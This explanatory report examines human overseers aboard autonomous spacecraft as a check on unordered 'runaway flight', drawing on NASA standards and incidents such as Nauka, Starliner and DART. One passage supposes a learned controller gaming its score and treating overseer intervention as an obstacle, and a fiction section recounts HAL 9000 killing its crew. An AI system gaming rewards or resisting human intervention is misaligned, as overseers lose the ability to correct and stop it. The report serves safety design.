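# Human overseers aboard autonomous spacecraft as a safeguard against runaway flight

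## What overseers aboard an autonomous spacecraft are meant to do

Spacecraft increasingly fly themselves. A flight computer estimates the craft's position, plans the next manoeuvre and fires the engines, often without anyone approving each step. Such a craft can also leave without being told to. One proposed safeguard is to keep trained people aboard, called overseers, whose duty is to watch the flight system and stop it if it goes wrong. A watch is the set period in which one named overseer is responsible for monitoring the craft.

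Overseers are there to stop runaway flight, a working term for powered motion, undocking or a course change that no authorised person ordered and that ordinary commands do not stop. Both conditions have to hold. If thrusters fire unexpectedly but shut off when a controller sends the usual command, the craft has had a malfunction, not runaway flight. A wrong burn ordered by a controller is not runaway flight either, because the error is in the order.

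On an ordinary day the software flies the craft and the overseers leave it alone. They have to notice when the craft is moving or about to move, find out whether anyone ordered it, and if nobody did, stop it without leaving everyone worse off. What counts as stopping depends on the phase of flight. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* contrasts a rover, which can halt and wait for help, with a capsule falling through the atmosphere, which has to keep steering. In orbit an overseer might cut off the engines. During re-entry the overseer would have to take over the steering, because switching it off could kill the crew.

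### Three causes of runaway flight

The simplest cause of runaway flight is a fault. NASA's technical standard for crewed spacecraft (2023) uses "fault" for any undesired state of a system, including software anomalies as well as broken parts. Some faults occur without human error. Gialich, in *Flight Software at AstroForge*, an article about an asteroid-mining company's computers, describes how a cosmic ray can flip a 1 in memory to a 0, changing a stored "spacecraft healthy" to "spacecraft unsafe". Faults have moved real spacecraft, including the Russian module Nauka, which fired its thrusters while docked to the International Space Station in 2021.

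A craft can also run away when all its parts are working, because a correct program acts on wrong information. The computer may have stored the wrong time, the wrong position or the wrong docking status. The program then takes a step that would have been right in some other situation, as Boeing's Starliner capsule did in 2019 when its clock was hours off.

The third cause is a system that pursues an aim its makers did not intend. This is hard to imagine in a program that follows a fixed list of steps, but it becomes possible when engineers train a controller instead of writing one. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a score for them and shifts towards whatever scored well, which may not be what the engineers intended when they chose the scoring. If a controller earns points for keeping clear of other objects, its best-scoring behaviour near a space station might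 be to leave. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, has used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to control a satellite in orbit, after extensive simulation and laboratory tests. There is no known case of a learned aim causing runaway flight.

The overseer's task depends heavily on the cause of the runaway. A fault will often show up as a reading out of range, and there may be a backup to switch to. A false belief may not show up on the displays at all, since they can draw on the same wrong value. The overseer then needs an independent source, such as a window or a wristwatch. An unintended aim could be worse still, because nothing is broken, the data are right, and a capable enough system might treat the overseer's intervention as an obstacle to a good score.

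### Automated, autonomous and other terms

"Automated" and "autonomous" are often confused. NASA uses "automated" to mean controlled automatically rather than by humans. It uses "autonomous" to mean able to operate independently of any system on Earth, without communication with mission control or live support from it, whether a person or a computer is in charge aboard. A crew steering by hand behind the Moon is therefore flying autonomously. A satellite whose computer does everything but needs fresh instructions from the ground each morning is automated but not autonomous. Companies and journalists mostly use "autonomous" to mean "run by software".

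NASA counts anyone aboard as crew if they are trained to monitor, operate and control all or part of the space system. A passenger is someone aboard with no responsibility for any mission task. Overseers are therefore crew even if they never steer, while a tourist looking at the same displays is a passenger.

The same standard defines manual control as the crew's ability to bypass the automation and control the craft directly. The crew must be able to fly any path, and take up any attitude (the direction in which the craft points), that the control system is capable of. A craft can coast sideways or backwards without harm, but its main engine pushes along a fixed line through the craft, so its attitude at ignition determines where the burn will send it. A manual override is more limited than manual control, since it is a crew action that cancels or replaces what the automation is doing. NASA's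 rules for crewed craft require one, within limits.

Delta-v is the total change of speed that a craft can make with its propellant. It equals the engine's exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the craft's full mass to its empty mass. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second and propellant making up a third of the full mass, delta-v is about 1.2 kilometres per second. This limits both how much a runaway burn can change the craft's speed and how late anyone can correct it. Leaving gravity aside, once the burn has used more than half of the delta-v, the craft has too little left to cancel the motion, even if someone stops the engine.

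An inhibit is a physical or electrical barrier that prevents a hazardous function until someone or something removes it. Examples include a closed valve between the tank and the engine, or an open switch in the ignition circuit. A line of code that checks whether a burn is allowed is not an inhibit, because it puts no such barrier between the computer and the engine.

### Who can stop the craft

Its own software, a control room on Earth, or people in the cabin can stop a runaway craft. The software is always there and acts fastest, but it is also the most likely to have gone wrong. Controllers on Earth have more people, computing power and time to think than any crew, and they may be the only safeguard needed for a satellite in low orbit with good radio coverage. They lose much of that advantage when the craft is far from Earth.

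Signals take only a little over a second to travel between Earth and the Moon, so the delay hardly matters there, but loss of contact does. On April 6, 2026, NASA's Orion capsule, carrying the Artemis II astronauts, passed behind the Moon and lost contact with Earth for about 40 minutes. Four days later, during re-entry, the hot plasma around the capsule cut the link again. As Eurasia Review points out, the mission relied on established flight-control systems and did not test AI in command, but any craft on that path would have lost contact in the same way.

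At Mars the delay becomes the main problem. A signal takes between about four and 24 minutes to arrive, depending on where the planets are, so a round trip can take nearly 50 minutes. If the craft with 1.2 kilometres per second of delta-v begins an unordered burn at a steady half a metre per second squared, it uses half of its delta-v in 20 minutes. This is the time to effect, the interval between the start of the trouble and irreversible harm. With Mars at its nearest, Earth learns of the burn after four minutes and an instant reply arrives after eight, when the craft has used 240 metres per second and is still recoverable. With Mars at its farthest, the first sign of trouble reaches Earth four minutes after the point of no return. Orion's loss of contact behind the Moon is also long enough to fit the same 20-minute burn twice.

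Even an open path to Earth does not guarantee a link, because deep-space radio needs very large antennas with powerful transmitters and sensitive receivers, and there are few of them. According to AstroForge's *Ground Communications*, NASA's Deep Space Network has more demand than it can meet, and private companies find it hard and expensive to get time there unless NASA sponsors the mission. AstroForge instead used commercial stations for Odin, the asteroid probe it launched in 2025 and later lost. According to the company's *Odin't*, the first signal reached the team about seven hours into the flight, through an amateur radio operator in Germany with a 22-metre dish, and at 15 hours mission control was still sending commands while trying to fix its ground stations.

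Regaining contact is also risky. Eurasia Review notes that a command can be right when controllers send it but wrong when it arrives, because the craft has since moved, burnt fuel or entered another phase of flight. A late order to fire an engine could itself cause damage.

That article proposes settling the craft's authority before launch and does not mention posting overseers aboard. The mission team would fix the permitted trajectories, the fuel reserves that the software may not touch and the decisions that need fresh approval, and the software would act freely within those limits. This is sensible for predictable silences, and there may be no alternative for a probe with nobody aboard. It is weaker against runaway flight because the software has to apply the limits to itself. If the computer's estimate of its position is wrong, it will compare that estimate with the permitted corridor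 and detect no problem. People aboard can provide a check that is independent of the computer, but only if their information and controls are also independent of it.

Overseers are an expensive check because they need air, food, living space and a way home. If they fail, they also share the craft's fate. Nobody would add a crew to a small asteroid probe just to guard against its software. The proposal makes most sense for craft that carry people anyway, or that could endanger people by leaving, such as a ship docked to a station.

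### How far automation had come by late 2026

Crewed flight is already heavily automated. SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which takes astronauts to the International Space Station, normally flies from launch to docking and from undocking to splashdown by following a stored series of steps, each triggered by a set time or condition. The astronauts watch the displays and can step in. Their role is close to an overseer's, although the software they watch only follows those steps and does not make its own plans.

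Software has begun to make some decisions on Mars. In 2022 a program called AEGIS on NASA's Perseverance rover chose rocks for one of the rover's instruments to examine, following scientific goals the mission team had set. In 2026 NASA announced the rover's first AI-planned drives. A generative AI system on Earth proposed the waypoints, and engineers tested the route in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover, before sending it. People still gave the permission to drive. Eurasia Review warns against mistaking this for an AI that improvises aboard the rover.

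AstroForge wants to do without that permission. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) describes the company's plan for Autonomy-1, a probe that would complete its whole mission after separating from the rocket without any commands from the ground. An onboard system named Solo would be in charge, making the probe autonomous in both NASA's sense and the everyday one. The probe may not carry a receiver for commands, in which case, with no crew aboard, only its own software could stop it. That risk may be acceptable for a small uncrewed probe far from anyone, but it would be much harder to defend for a ship with people in it.

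Before that, AstroForge intends to fly Solo in "shadow mode" on another probe, DeepSpace-2. In shadow mode, software generally works out what it would do from the live data while people control the craft, and engineers later compare the two sets of decisions. DeepSpace-2 appears not to have launched as of early December 2026. It was to share a rocket with IM-3, Intuitive Machines' third Moon lander. NASA's schedule puts IM-3 in early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), and Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* gives the target as March or April. If both AstroForge missions keep to their dates, the engineers will have at most about nine months to learn from the first before the second leaves. What they can learn is also limited, because the software's decisions aren't carried out in shadow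 mode. A small error that would have grown from one burn to the next may therefore look harmless in the comparison.

### The idea in fiction

The idea of a crew fighting its own ship comes from fiction, which is not evidence about real spacecraft. *Mr. Spaceship* (Dick, 1953) is an early example, in which a dying professor's brain is wired into a warship to pilot it. The people aboard are there to run a test flight, and nobody has the job of guarding against a runaway. A pilot takes off manually and hands control to the brain once the ship is past the Moon. Kramer, the engineer behind the project, then gives the brain course changes through a microphone. When the ship runs away, the pilot switches back to manual and finds the controls dead, because the professor had arranged for the wiring to be changed so that everything runs through the brain. The pilot had noticed the changes before take-off,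 and the security commander had approved them without understanding them. The men jump out in spacesuits, but only after the brain agrees to open the hatch. The best-known example is HAL 9000 in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer that runs a ship bound for Jupiter and kills all but one of its crew. The survivor, Dave Bowman, gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down by pulling out its memory modules.

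## How spacecraft have moved without orders, and who could have stopped them

Real spacecraft have moved without orders because of a stuck thruster, as on Gemini 8 in 1966, a programming error or a wrong number in memory. A team that wants to post overseers aboard a craft has to begin by listing the ways it could fly off, and these cases are the best source. For each one, the team needs to know what error set the craft moving, how it moved, how much time people had, who held a working control and what ended the motion. The question of who held a working control is the easiest to overlook, because a craft can obey commands for nearly its whole flight and still pass through a few hours when nobody can reach it. The Russian module Nauka moved without orders during such a gap.

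### Nauka, July 2021

Nauka, a laboratory of about 20 tonnes, flew to the International Space Station on its own engines and docked at 9:29 a.m. US Eastern time on July 29, 2021. *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (Bartels, 2021) reports that about three hours later, cosmonauts Oleg Novitsky and Pyotr Dubrov were in the adjoining Zvezda module, getting ready to open the hatch. The station started to drift at 12:34, according to Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021). At 12:42 Mission Control in Houston declared a loss of attitude control. Zebulon Scoville, the flight director, had at first wondered whether the warning was false. EarthSky's *The Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling*, drawing on a New York Times interview, reports that he then looked up at the video monitors and saw ice and firing thrusters.

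Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the station's Russian segment, said the next day that a brief software failure had caused the module to carry out a command to fire its engines "for withdrawal". Sergei Krikalev, who ran crewed programmes at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said the control system had operated as if Nauka had not yet docked, according to The Moscow Times' *ISS Docking Mishap Could Have Knock-On Effects* (2021). This is consistent with Solovyov's account, because a module that is still approaching a station has to be able to back away from it. Nauka apparently began to back away with the docking hooks already closed.

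The hooks held, so the thrust turned the whole station. How strongly a thruster turns a craft depends on its force and on its lever arm, which is its distance from the craft's centre of mass. Nauka stuck out from the station, so its thrusters had a long lever arm. Zvezda's thrusters pushed the other way but were too weak. Controllers then switched to the thrusters of a Progress cargo ship docked on the side facing away from Earth. These had more force and a longer lever arm than Zvezda's. Accounts differ on who started the counter-thrust. Bartels reports that the station's computers ordered Zvezda to fire, while Astronomy credits controllers in Moscow, to whom Houston had handed over control.

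NASA first said that the station had tilted by 45 degrees, but days later corrected this to about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. The station came to rest upside down and then turned back through 180 degrees. The crew did not feel the motion, which peaked at 0.56 degrees per second, a rate at which a full turn takes about 11 minutes.

None of the seven people aboard could switch Nauka off. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) reproduces posts in which Scoville explained why. The module had only just docked, so nobody had yet set up a way to command it through the station. Commands had to come by radio from Russian ground stations, and the next pass over Russia was about 70 minutes away. The station was back under control at 1:29, about 55 minutes after it began to drift and before anyone could have sent Nauka an order.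 Russian controllers used a later pass to make sure the thrusters could not fire again. Solovyov said the command connection between station and module was in place by the next day.

Zak (2021), in *Soyuz MS-18 mission to support ISS expansion lifts off*, says that the cosmonauts Novitsky and Dubrov had prepared to steer Nauka by hand during the final approach if the automatic system failed. Scoville's remark that there was "no way to stop MLM", another name for the module, implies that this training was no help once it had docked. Nobody could shut the module down from inside either, because the hatch was still closed. SpaceNews' *Station loses attitude control after Nauka docking, Starliner launch delayed* confirms that the cosmonauts had not yet entered. The crew closed the protective shutters on the station's windows, opened them again when they needed to look out, and reported flakes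 drifting past, which NASA's station manager attributed to the jets. These observations helped Houston confirm what was happening but gave nobody a way to stop it.

It is still unclear why the firing stopped. Scoville put its length at about 15 minutes and did not know what had ended it. Odyssey (2021), an engineering firm with two people on duty in Mission Control that day, says about 20 minutes and gives no reason. Astronomy and Smithsonian magazine's *What's Going on With Russia's Space Program?* both say that the module ran out of propellant. This is plausible, because an earlier programming mistake had already wasted fuel on the way to the station. But controllers would hardly have needed to disable thrusters that had no propellant, unless they were being careful or did not know it had run out. Inquirer Technology's early report, *International Space Station thrown out of control by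 misfire of Russian module*, says the engines were "switched off" but does not say by whom. Scoville's account of the radio coverage rules out a command from the ground, and the crew had no command path, so no person switched the engines off.

NASA found the station in good shape, though Krikalev warned that the firing had put extra load on the motors and frames of the solar panels. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the station could have safely withstood the firing, so the limit is known only to be longer than 15 or 20 minutes. If an empty tank did save the station, a module arriving with more fuel would have forced it to counter the thrusters for longer.

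### Starliner, December 2019

Boeing's Starliner capsule at first had the opposite problem, on an uncrewed test flight to the station that NASA required before Boeing could carry astronauts. Its main engines stayed off when they should have fired, and its small thrusters then burnt propellant that it needed for later. Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues (2021), NASA flight directors who worked on the mission, describe the flight in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft*.

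Three programs called sequencers ran Starliner's flight. Each worked through a list of steps and began a step when a condition was met, such as reaching a certain distance from the station. The burn that would put the capsule into a lasting orbit was timed for 31 minutes after liftoff. But Starliner had taken the wrong time from the rocket's computers, so its clock was about 11 hours ahead. The software calculated that the time for the burn, and for the turn that should come before it, had already passed.

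So the capsule coasted on without the burn. At a briefing three hours after launch, NASA administrator Jim Bridenstine said that thrusters had fired to hold a precise alignment at the wrong time and had used up propellant, SpaceNews reported.

Controllers in Houston noticed and prepared a burn of their own. They had to send several commands to synchronize the sequencers, over a radio link that kept dropping out. Dempsey and colleagues attributed the dropouts to interference from various sources. Boeing's Jim Chilton first suspected a gap in coverage as the capsule switched relay satellites. A day later, according to GeekWire, he told reporters that the misfires had left Starliner poorly positioned for its antennas to lock on.

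Some of the commands arrived too late, and the burn began while the capsule was still holding its solar panels towards the Sun, with engines and thrusters pushing along several axes at once. The controllers only partly corrected the capsule's attitude during the burn. They stopped the burn once the capsule had reached a safe height. By then Starliner had used up the propellant needed for docking, part of it on the rescue. The capsule descended automatically and without trouble, and landed in New Mexico on December 22, about 49 hours after launch.

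Starliner only partly fits the definition of runaway flight. Nobody ordered the thruster firings, and ordinary commands did not get through in time to prevent the waste of propellant, but the larger danger came from a missed burn. If nobody had stepped in, the capsule would have fallen back into the atmosphere. An overseer may therefore have to start an engine as well as stop one.

### The three-legged stool

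Starliner was designed to carry a crew, and Boeing's safety case relied on them. NASA required that no two failures or operator errors, in any combination, should kill or disable anyone or destroy the craft. Designers can meet such a rule by fitting spare equipment, and they can also count a crew member who notices and deals with a failure as one layer of protection. Dempsey and colleagues call the crew a "leg" of the design.

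With no crew aboard Starliner, Boeing mostly gave the crew's work to controllers on Earth rather than add another flight computer or a second, independent program for a single flight. Flight directors call the resulting arrangement a three-legged stool. The onboard software was supposed to detect and handle faults by itself. The ground team watched the software and would send commands if it failed to do so. The station's crew would monitor Starliner's data as it approached and order it to break off if it went outside preset limits.

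Oversight from the ground depended on a radio link and on faults developing slowly enough for people to diagnose them and respond. Where Boeing judged that controllers could not respond in time, it changed the software, for example to make the Starliner capsule abandon its approach automatically if one computer failed close to the station. With no crew to check Starliner's position by eye, the ground team fed raw sensor measurements into separate navigation software to confirm the position the capsule's own computer had calculated. Starliner also had to stop at the edge of a safety zone around the station and wait until controllers allowed it to enter.

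These safeguards were strongest near the station, where a collision could have killed people. The clock error struck half an hour after launch, before the station crew's part in the plan had begun. The software was working from a false time, so only the controllers were left as a safeguard, and their link to the spacecraft was intermittent. The sequencers also lacked a cross-check of the burn time at this point, although Boeing had put such checks elsewhere in the software. Boeing was to add the missing check for the next flight.

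### Could astronauts have saved the docking?

On the day after launch, Bridenstine said that a crew might well have been able to take control and put Starliner back on the path to the station. Steve Stich, then deputy manager of NASA's commercial crew programme, said only that a crew gives better options for some failures. Mike Fincke and Nicole Mann, who were training for the first crewed flight, agreed that they could have done something.

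Astronauts would have known that a long engine burn was due about half an hour after liftoff, and they would have felt that it had not happened. Any display of the time since launch would have been wrong by 11 hours, an error they could have spotted at once by checking a wristwatch.

A crew would probably have been able to act on it, too. NASA required that a crew could override the automation in every phase of flight, and someone at the panel does not need a relay satellite to do so. The crew could have pointed the capsule the right way before firing the engines, which the controllers had been unable to do in time.

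The propellant saved would have depended on how quickly the crew worked out what was wrong. No part had failed, and each sequencer was acting correctly for the time it had been given. To take over, the crew would have had to leave the automatic sequence and later rejoin it, which Dempsey and colleagues describe as a complex operation suited to a coasting capsule, not one in the middle of a burn. The crew would also have needed figures for the new burn, which on the real flight came from the ground.

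The narrow margin supports Bridenstine's view. The flight directors write that the station was just barely out of reach, so even a modest saving might have been enough. But nobody has tested this. The closest test would be to give astronauts the same fault without warning in a simulator, and none of the officials cited one. They were speaking within about a day of launch, before anyone had finished the investigation, and they all had reasons to want confidence in the next flight. It is believable that a crew would have had a better chance than the controllers, but it is a guess that a crew would have saved the docking.

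### DART, Clementine and Soyuz MS-18

DART, a NASA spacecraft launched on April 15, 2005, was meant to find and manoeuvre around an old satellite, MUBLCOM, without human help. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that DART's makers gave it no means of receiving commands because they thought this suited a test of autonomy. AstroForge may make the same choice for Autonomy-1.

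DART's software kept an estimate of the craft's position and speed and compared it with measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from its main satellite-navigation receiver, whose speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The team knew of this bug but had never installed the fix. A late and poorly tested change had also made the software rely too heavily on its own estimate, so the error could not settle. The software reset about every three minutes, and the thrusters kept firing to correct course errors that existed only in the computer's estimate.

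People on the ground noticed odd navigation data from DART during the first eight hours and later saw it using fuel much too fast, but they could do nothing about either. DART was supposed to begin measuring its distance to the satellite MUBLCOM after flying through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius. It missed the sphere by less than two metres, so it had an accurate direction to MUBLCOM but no accurate distance, and it steered straight into the satellite. It hit at 1.5 metres per second, while its computer calculated that it was 130 metres away and moving backward.

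DART had a collision-avoidance system, which came on 83 seconds before the crash. It used the same navigation data as the steering, so it could not take effective action. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault defeats two safeguards counted as separate. If the closing speed was steady, MUBLCOM was about 125 metres away when the system came on. Someone with a window and a stop button would have had a fair chance of preventing the collision. Both craft survived, and MUBLCOM returned to service.

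The US probe Clementine had finished mapping the Moon and was on its way to an asteroid when a computer malfunction set off its thrusters on May 7, 1994. They fired for about 11 minutes, until the propellant for controlling its attitude was gone, and left the probe spinning at about 80 turns a minute. Although Clementine could receive commands, controllers did not regain control in time, and it never reached the asteroid.

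A limit on how much propellant a firing may use can prevent that sort of loss, and the Soyuz MS-18 capsule had such a limit. On October 15, 2021, two days before the capsule was to take three people home from the station, Russian controllers ran a planned test of its thrusters. The test began at 5:02 a.m. Eastern time, according to SpaceRef. The thrusters kept firing after the test should have ended, and at 5:13 the station lost attitude control for the second time in three months. It turned by 57 degrees, and flight controllers steadied it within half an hour.

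Zak's industry sources blame an error in the instructions mission control sent Novitsky. They say the capsule automatically stopped the firing once it had used the propellant set aside for the test, leaving the landing supply untouched. Space.com's *Errant Russian spacecraft thruster firing tilts space station by accident again* reports that a NASA flight director gave the astronauts the same explanation that morning, though it was still unconfirmed. If Zak's sources are right, this is a borderline case of runaway flight, because people had ordered the test but not such a long firing. It is also the only one of the five cases in which a trained person was closely involved in operating the craft when it misfired, and even then a preset limit apparently ended the firing.

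### The cases side by side

| Case | Triggering error | Motion | Time available | Who held a working control | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clementine, 1994 | Computer malfunction | Thrusters fired and left the probe spinning at about 80 turns a minute | About 11 minutes until the tank was empty | Controllers on Earth in principle, but not in time | Propellant ran out |
| DART, 2005 | Wrong speed data and a navigation design that could not absorb the error | Constant needless corrections, then a collision at 1.5 metres per second | Hours of warning signs; 83 seconds after collision avoidance came on | Nobody | The collision, then a programmed retirement |
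| Starliner, 2019 | Clock wrong by about 11 hours | Missed insertion burn and wasteful thruster firing | Less than one orbit | Controllers on Earth, over a patchy link | A burn commanded from the ground |
| Nauka, 2021 | Software carried out a withdrawal command after docking | Station turned about 540 degrees | Unknown, but longer than the 15 to 20 minutes of firing | Nobody for Nauka itself; controllers could fire other thrusters against it | Firing stopped for a disputed reason; other thrusters restored attitude |
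| Soyuz MS-18, 2021 | Probably wrong instructions for a thruster test | Station turned 57 degrees | About 11 minutes from the start of the test to loss of control | Unclear for the capsule; controllers could fire other thrusters against it | Probably an automatic propellant limit |

All of these cases came from faults, mistakes or false beliefs, and none of the craft had an aim of its own. DART followed a timed list of fixed commands, and Starliner's sequencers worked as designed but with the wrong time. Starliner carried out the commands from Houston that reached it. A team can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about missing controls and lost radio links, but not about how overseers would fare against software that worked to keep them from interfering.

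No one aboard stopped the motion in any of the five cases. This is limited evidence against overseers, since three of the craft were empty and the crew had no way to command Nauka. Quick successes are also easy to miss, because a crew that stops a bad firing in two seconds may leave only one line in a list of incidents.

### People aboard or people on Earth

Four of these five craft were in low Earth orbit, where signal delay, the usual argument for a crew, is tiny. The link itself failed there, and the runaway motion may have broken it. Zak points out that when the station turns unexpectedly, its antennas no longer point at the relay satellites, and the crew may have to respond alone. Contact with the station dropped out twice, for several minutes each time, while Nauka was firing. If Chilton was right about Starliner's antennas, the capsule's misfires also cut off the people trying to correct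 them. A safety plan may therefore be wrong to count the onboard software and the ground team as two separate protections, because a failure of the first can cut off the second.

A crew doesn't depend on that link and can look outside. DART's computer calculated that the satellite was moving away, but anyone at a window would have seen that it was not. People aboard can also catch mistakes made on Earth. NASA's *Significant Incidents in Human Spaceflight* (2024) records that controllers sent wrong re-entry data to Gemini 5 in 1965 and that the crew corrected the descent by hand. It also lists Soyuz TM-5 in 1988, which is about the closest case on record to an overseer doing the job as intended. The crew stopped the capsule from wrongly firing the charges that separate its service module, which held the main engine they still needed after two failed attempts to leave orbit.

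Physical access is a more doubtful advantage. It did not help on Nauka, because the hatch was closed and the thrusters were outside. It also lets people cause failures by accident. In July 1997, three weeks after a cargo ship had hit the Russian station Mir, someone aboard accidentally unplugged a computer's power cable, and the station lost attitude control and power. On Skylab 4 in 1974, the wrong circuit breakers were open during the return to Earth, and the capsule lost its automatic control.

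Starliner benefited from having a larger team on Earth. While training for the flight, the Houston controllers found that they needed one person whose whole job was to follow the automation and predict where it would get stuck. In one rehearsal of the return to Earth, controllers blocked a step that they knew would fail. Several later steps had been waiting for that one, and they all ran at once, so the team had to undo preparations for re-entry by hand. The 2019 flight had a second software error, which could have destroyed the capsule on its way down. Engineers on the ground found it by going back through the code and sent up a correction before re-entry. Two or three astronauts aboard would have had little chance of finding it.

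The station costs NASA about $3 billion a year, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the International Space Station* (2021), or roughly 27 times what the whole DART mission cost. Most of the people aboard are doing research and maintenance, so this is not the cost of keeping watch, but it gives an idea of what it takes to keep people in orbit.

Overseers also add weight, which reduces the reserve that makes a runaway recoverable. Suppose the craft in the Mars example, with its exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second and delta-v of 1.2, weighs 30 tonnes when full, 10 of them propellant. If a cabin, supplies and a small crew add 5 tonnes, the delta-v falls to 3 × ln(35/25), about 1.0 kilometres per second, so the craft starts its flight with a sixth less reserve.

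Ground controllers can therefore protect an uncrewed spacecraft near Earth, as long as the radio link works even when the craft is pointing the wrong way and problems develop slowly enough for them to respond. A receiver for ground commands would have helped DART far more than a person aboard.

Most crewed craft will have both people aboard and controllers on Earth, so decisions must be divided between them. Boeing did this for Starliner one hazard at a time. If the rocket fails during the climb, an automatic system triggers the escape, because people would react too slowly. If the cabin springs a leak, the commander or ground controllers decide whether to escape, since escaping is itself dangerous and the software is not good at determining whether the leak justifies the risk. After landing, a person releases the parachutes, because NASA feared that the software might release them while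 the capsule was still in the air.

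## Giving overseers controls that the flight computer cannot refuse

A person aboard is a safeguard only if the stop control works when the flight computer is wrong. Many controls in a modern cockpit send requests to that computer, so tapping "abort" on a screen works only if the software is still running properly. When Nauka fired its thrusters, the station's crew had no way to send it a command to stop.

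Flight software does three main jobs in sequence. Navigation works out where the craft is and how fast it is moving, guidance chooses a path from there to the target, and flight control turns that path into commands to individual engines and thrusters. An error in an early step carries into the later ones. On DART, a wrong speed reading in navigation caused repeated, needless thruster firings. An overseer's control that acts later in the sequence therefore still works after more kinds of failure.

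### Four levels of control

The mildest control lets the overseer ask the automation to change its plan. The overseer chooses "hold" or "retreat", and the computer works out the burns. This needs only software and a display, and the overseer doesn't have to be a pilot. It works when the plan is bad but the computer is sound, for instance after someone on Earth has entered the wrong target. If the computer has the wrong position, it will plan the retreat from the wrong place, and if it has frozen, nothing will happen. Starliner's controllers were working at this level in 2019, when they had to resynchronize the capsule's sequencers before it would fire its engines.

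An overseer who bypasses guidance steers the craft directly, usually with a hand controller, while the flight-control software still decides which thrusters to fire. This works even when the plan and navigation are wrong, as long as the overseer has a window or a separate instrument to steer by. A pilot aboard DART could have backed away from the satellite this way. The overseer loses this control if the flight-control software crashes, or if the controls are on a touchscreen and the display goes dead. The craft must also handle well enough to fly by hand. When no failure has degraded the flight controls, NASA requires a score of 1 to 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which test pilots rate a craft's handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

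A separate flight-control path is a second set of electronics, with its own power and wiring, that connects the overseer's hand controls to the thrusters. It keeps working when the main computers have all failed. It also adds weight, testing and another way for a thruster to fire by mistake. If any part of it is not separate from the main system, one fault can still disable both. NASA gives the example of backups of different designs whose power cables run through one conduit, so that a single cut disables them all.

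The last resort is to cut the power or propellant to the engines. This works despite nearly any software failure, including a trained controller pursuing an aim nobody intended, but only if engineers design the valve system correctly. Many thruster valves spring shut when they lose power, but latching valves stay in their last position, so cutting their power during a burn leaves them open. There must also be a second valve upstream in case the first jams open. The cutoff switch must also disconnect the computer from the valve, or the computer could reopen it.

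A spacecraft cannot steer with its thrusters cut off. On Gemini 8 in 1966, the crew stopped a violent spin by shutting down the main set of thrusters and steadying the capsule with a second set meant for re-entry. They survived, but mission rules required them to come home early. A craft with overseers should therefore have one cutoff for the main engine and another for the small thrusters, so that stopping a burn does not leave it tumbling. It also needs the milder controls, because someone still has to fly it home after the engines have stopped.

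### What NASA requires, clause by clause

NASA's technical standard for crewed spacecraft, NASA-STD-8719.29, covers most of this topic. When NASA approved it in December 2023, it copied the rules unchanged from an older directive and deferred many of its own experts' comments to a future revision. That revision does not seem to have been published. In May 2026, NASA's *HR-42* and *HR-51*, the software handbook entries for the clauses on override and manual control, still listed only the original version.

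Clause 4.3.5 requires the system to have some way to mitigate software misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. NASA explains that it is very difficult to prove that complex software contains no hazardous behaviour, so designers have to assume that some will get through. The clause covers wrong outputs as well as crashes. It does not prescribe a method, which depends on the phase of flight and the time to effect. A second program could satisfy the clause, so it does not by itself require a human overseer.

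Clause 4.4.1 requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the craft wherever that is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. Monitoring means being able to tell where the craft is, what condition it is in and what it is doing. NASA suggests that designers could give the crew control of any valve or relay that a computer can operate. It recognises, however, that nobody could work the individual valves that meter propellant into an engine, so the crew can instead have a throttle that moves them together.

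Clause 4.4.2 requires a manual override of high-level automation, including automatic aborts and mode changes. Clause 4.5.1 goes further and requires manual control. NASA considers an independent flight-control system the most robust way to provide it. At minimum, manual control must bypass guidance, and choosing from a menu of options that the guidance software generates does not count. This minimum would therefore let overseers stop a craft that was following a bad plan, but not one whose flight-control software had failed.

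Clause 4.6.1 covers an uncrewed visitor, such as a cargo ship approaching a station. The crew must at least be able to order it to hold, continue or break out (leave the approach and move away). These orders are requests to the visitor's computer, so they are the mildest of the four levels. If that computer has failed, the crew may have to move their own craft instead.

NASA's definition of such close operations includes docking, up to the opening of the hatch. The Russian module Nauka fired its thrusters in 2021 while its hatch was still shut, so the clause would have covered it if the 2023 NASA standard had applied to Russian modules at the time.

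Clause 4.3.1 of the standard requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and clause 4.3.2 forbids designers to count emergency equipment towards meeting that requirement. NASA's reason is that a fire extinguisher, for example, cannot prevent a fire from starting and may not put it out. The standard has no clause specifically on engine inhibits, but a special cutoff for runaway flight might well count as emergency equipment, in which case the craft would have to meet clause 4.3.1 without it.

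### When taking over would be the catastrophe

Clause 4.4.2 does not require the crew to have an override where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The clearest case is the climb through the atmosphere, up to about 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), where a rocket has to keep to a narrow path or the air will break it up. The crew usually have no source for that path except the guidance they would be overriding. Clause 4.5.1 also makes an exception for this phase, requiring aborts to start automatically, as on Starliner. The crew and ground control must still be able to start one, since they may have data that the automatic system lacks.

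The exception is reasonable, but designers could apply it too broadly. If a company builds a lander that nobody could fly by hand, a takeover would be catastrophic, and the company could argue that no override is needed. Even if the lander satisfied the override rule, it would still break the manual-control rule in 4.5.1, whose only exception is for the climb through the atmosphere. NASA's managers and its independent technical authorities decide together how to apply the override clause to each craft, so it matters a lot how early they examine each design.

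### The deep-space rules

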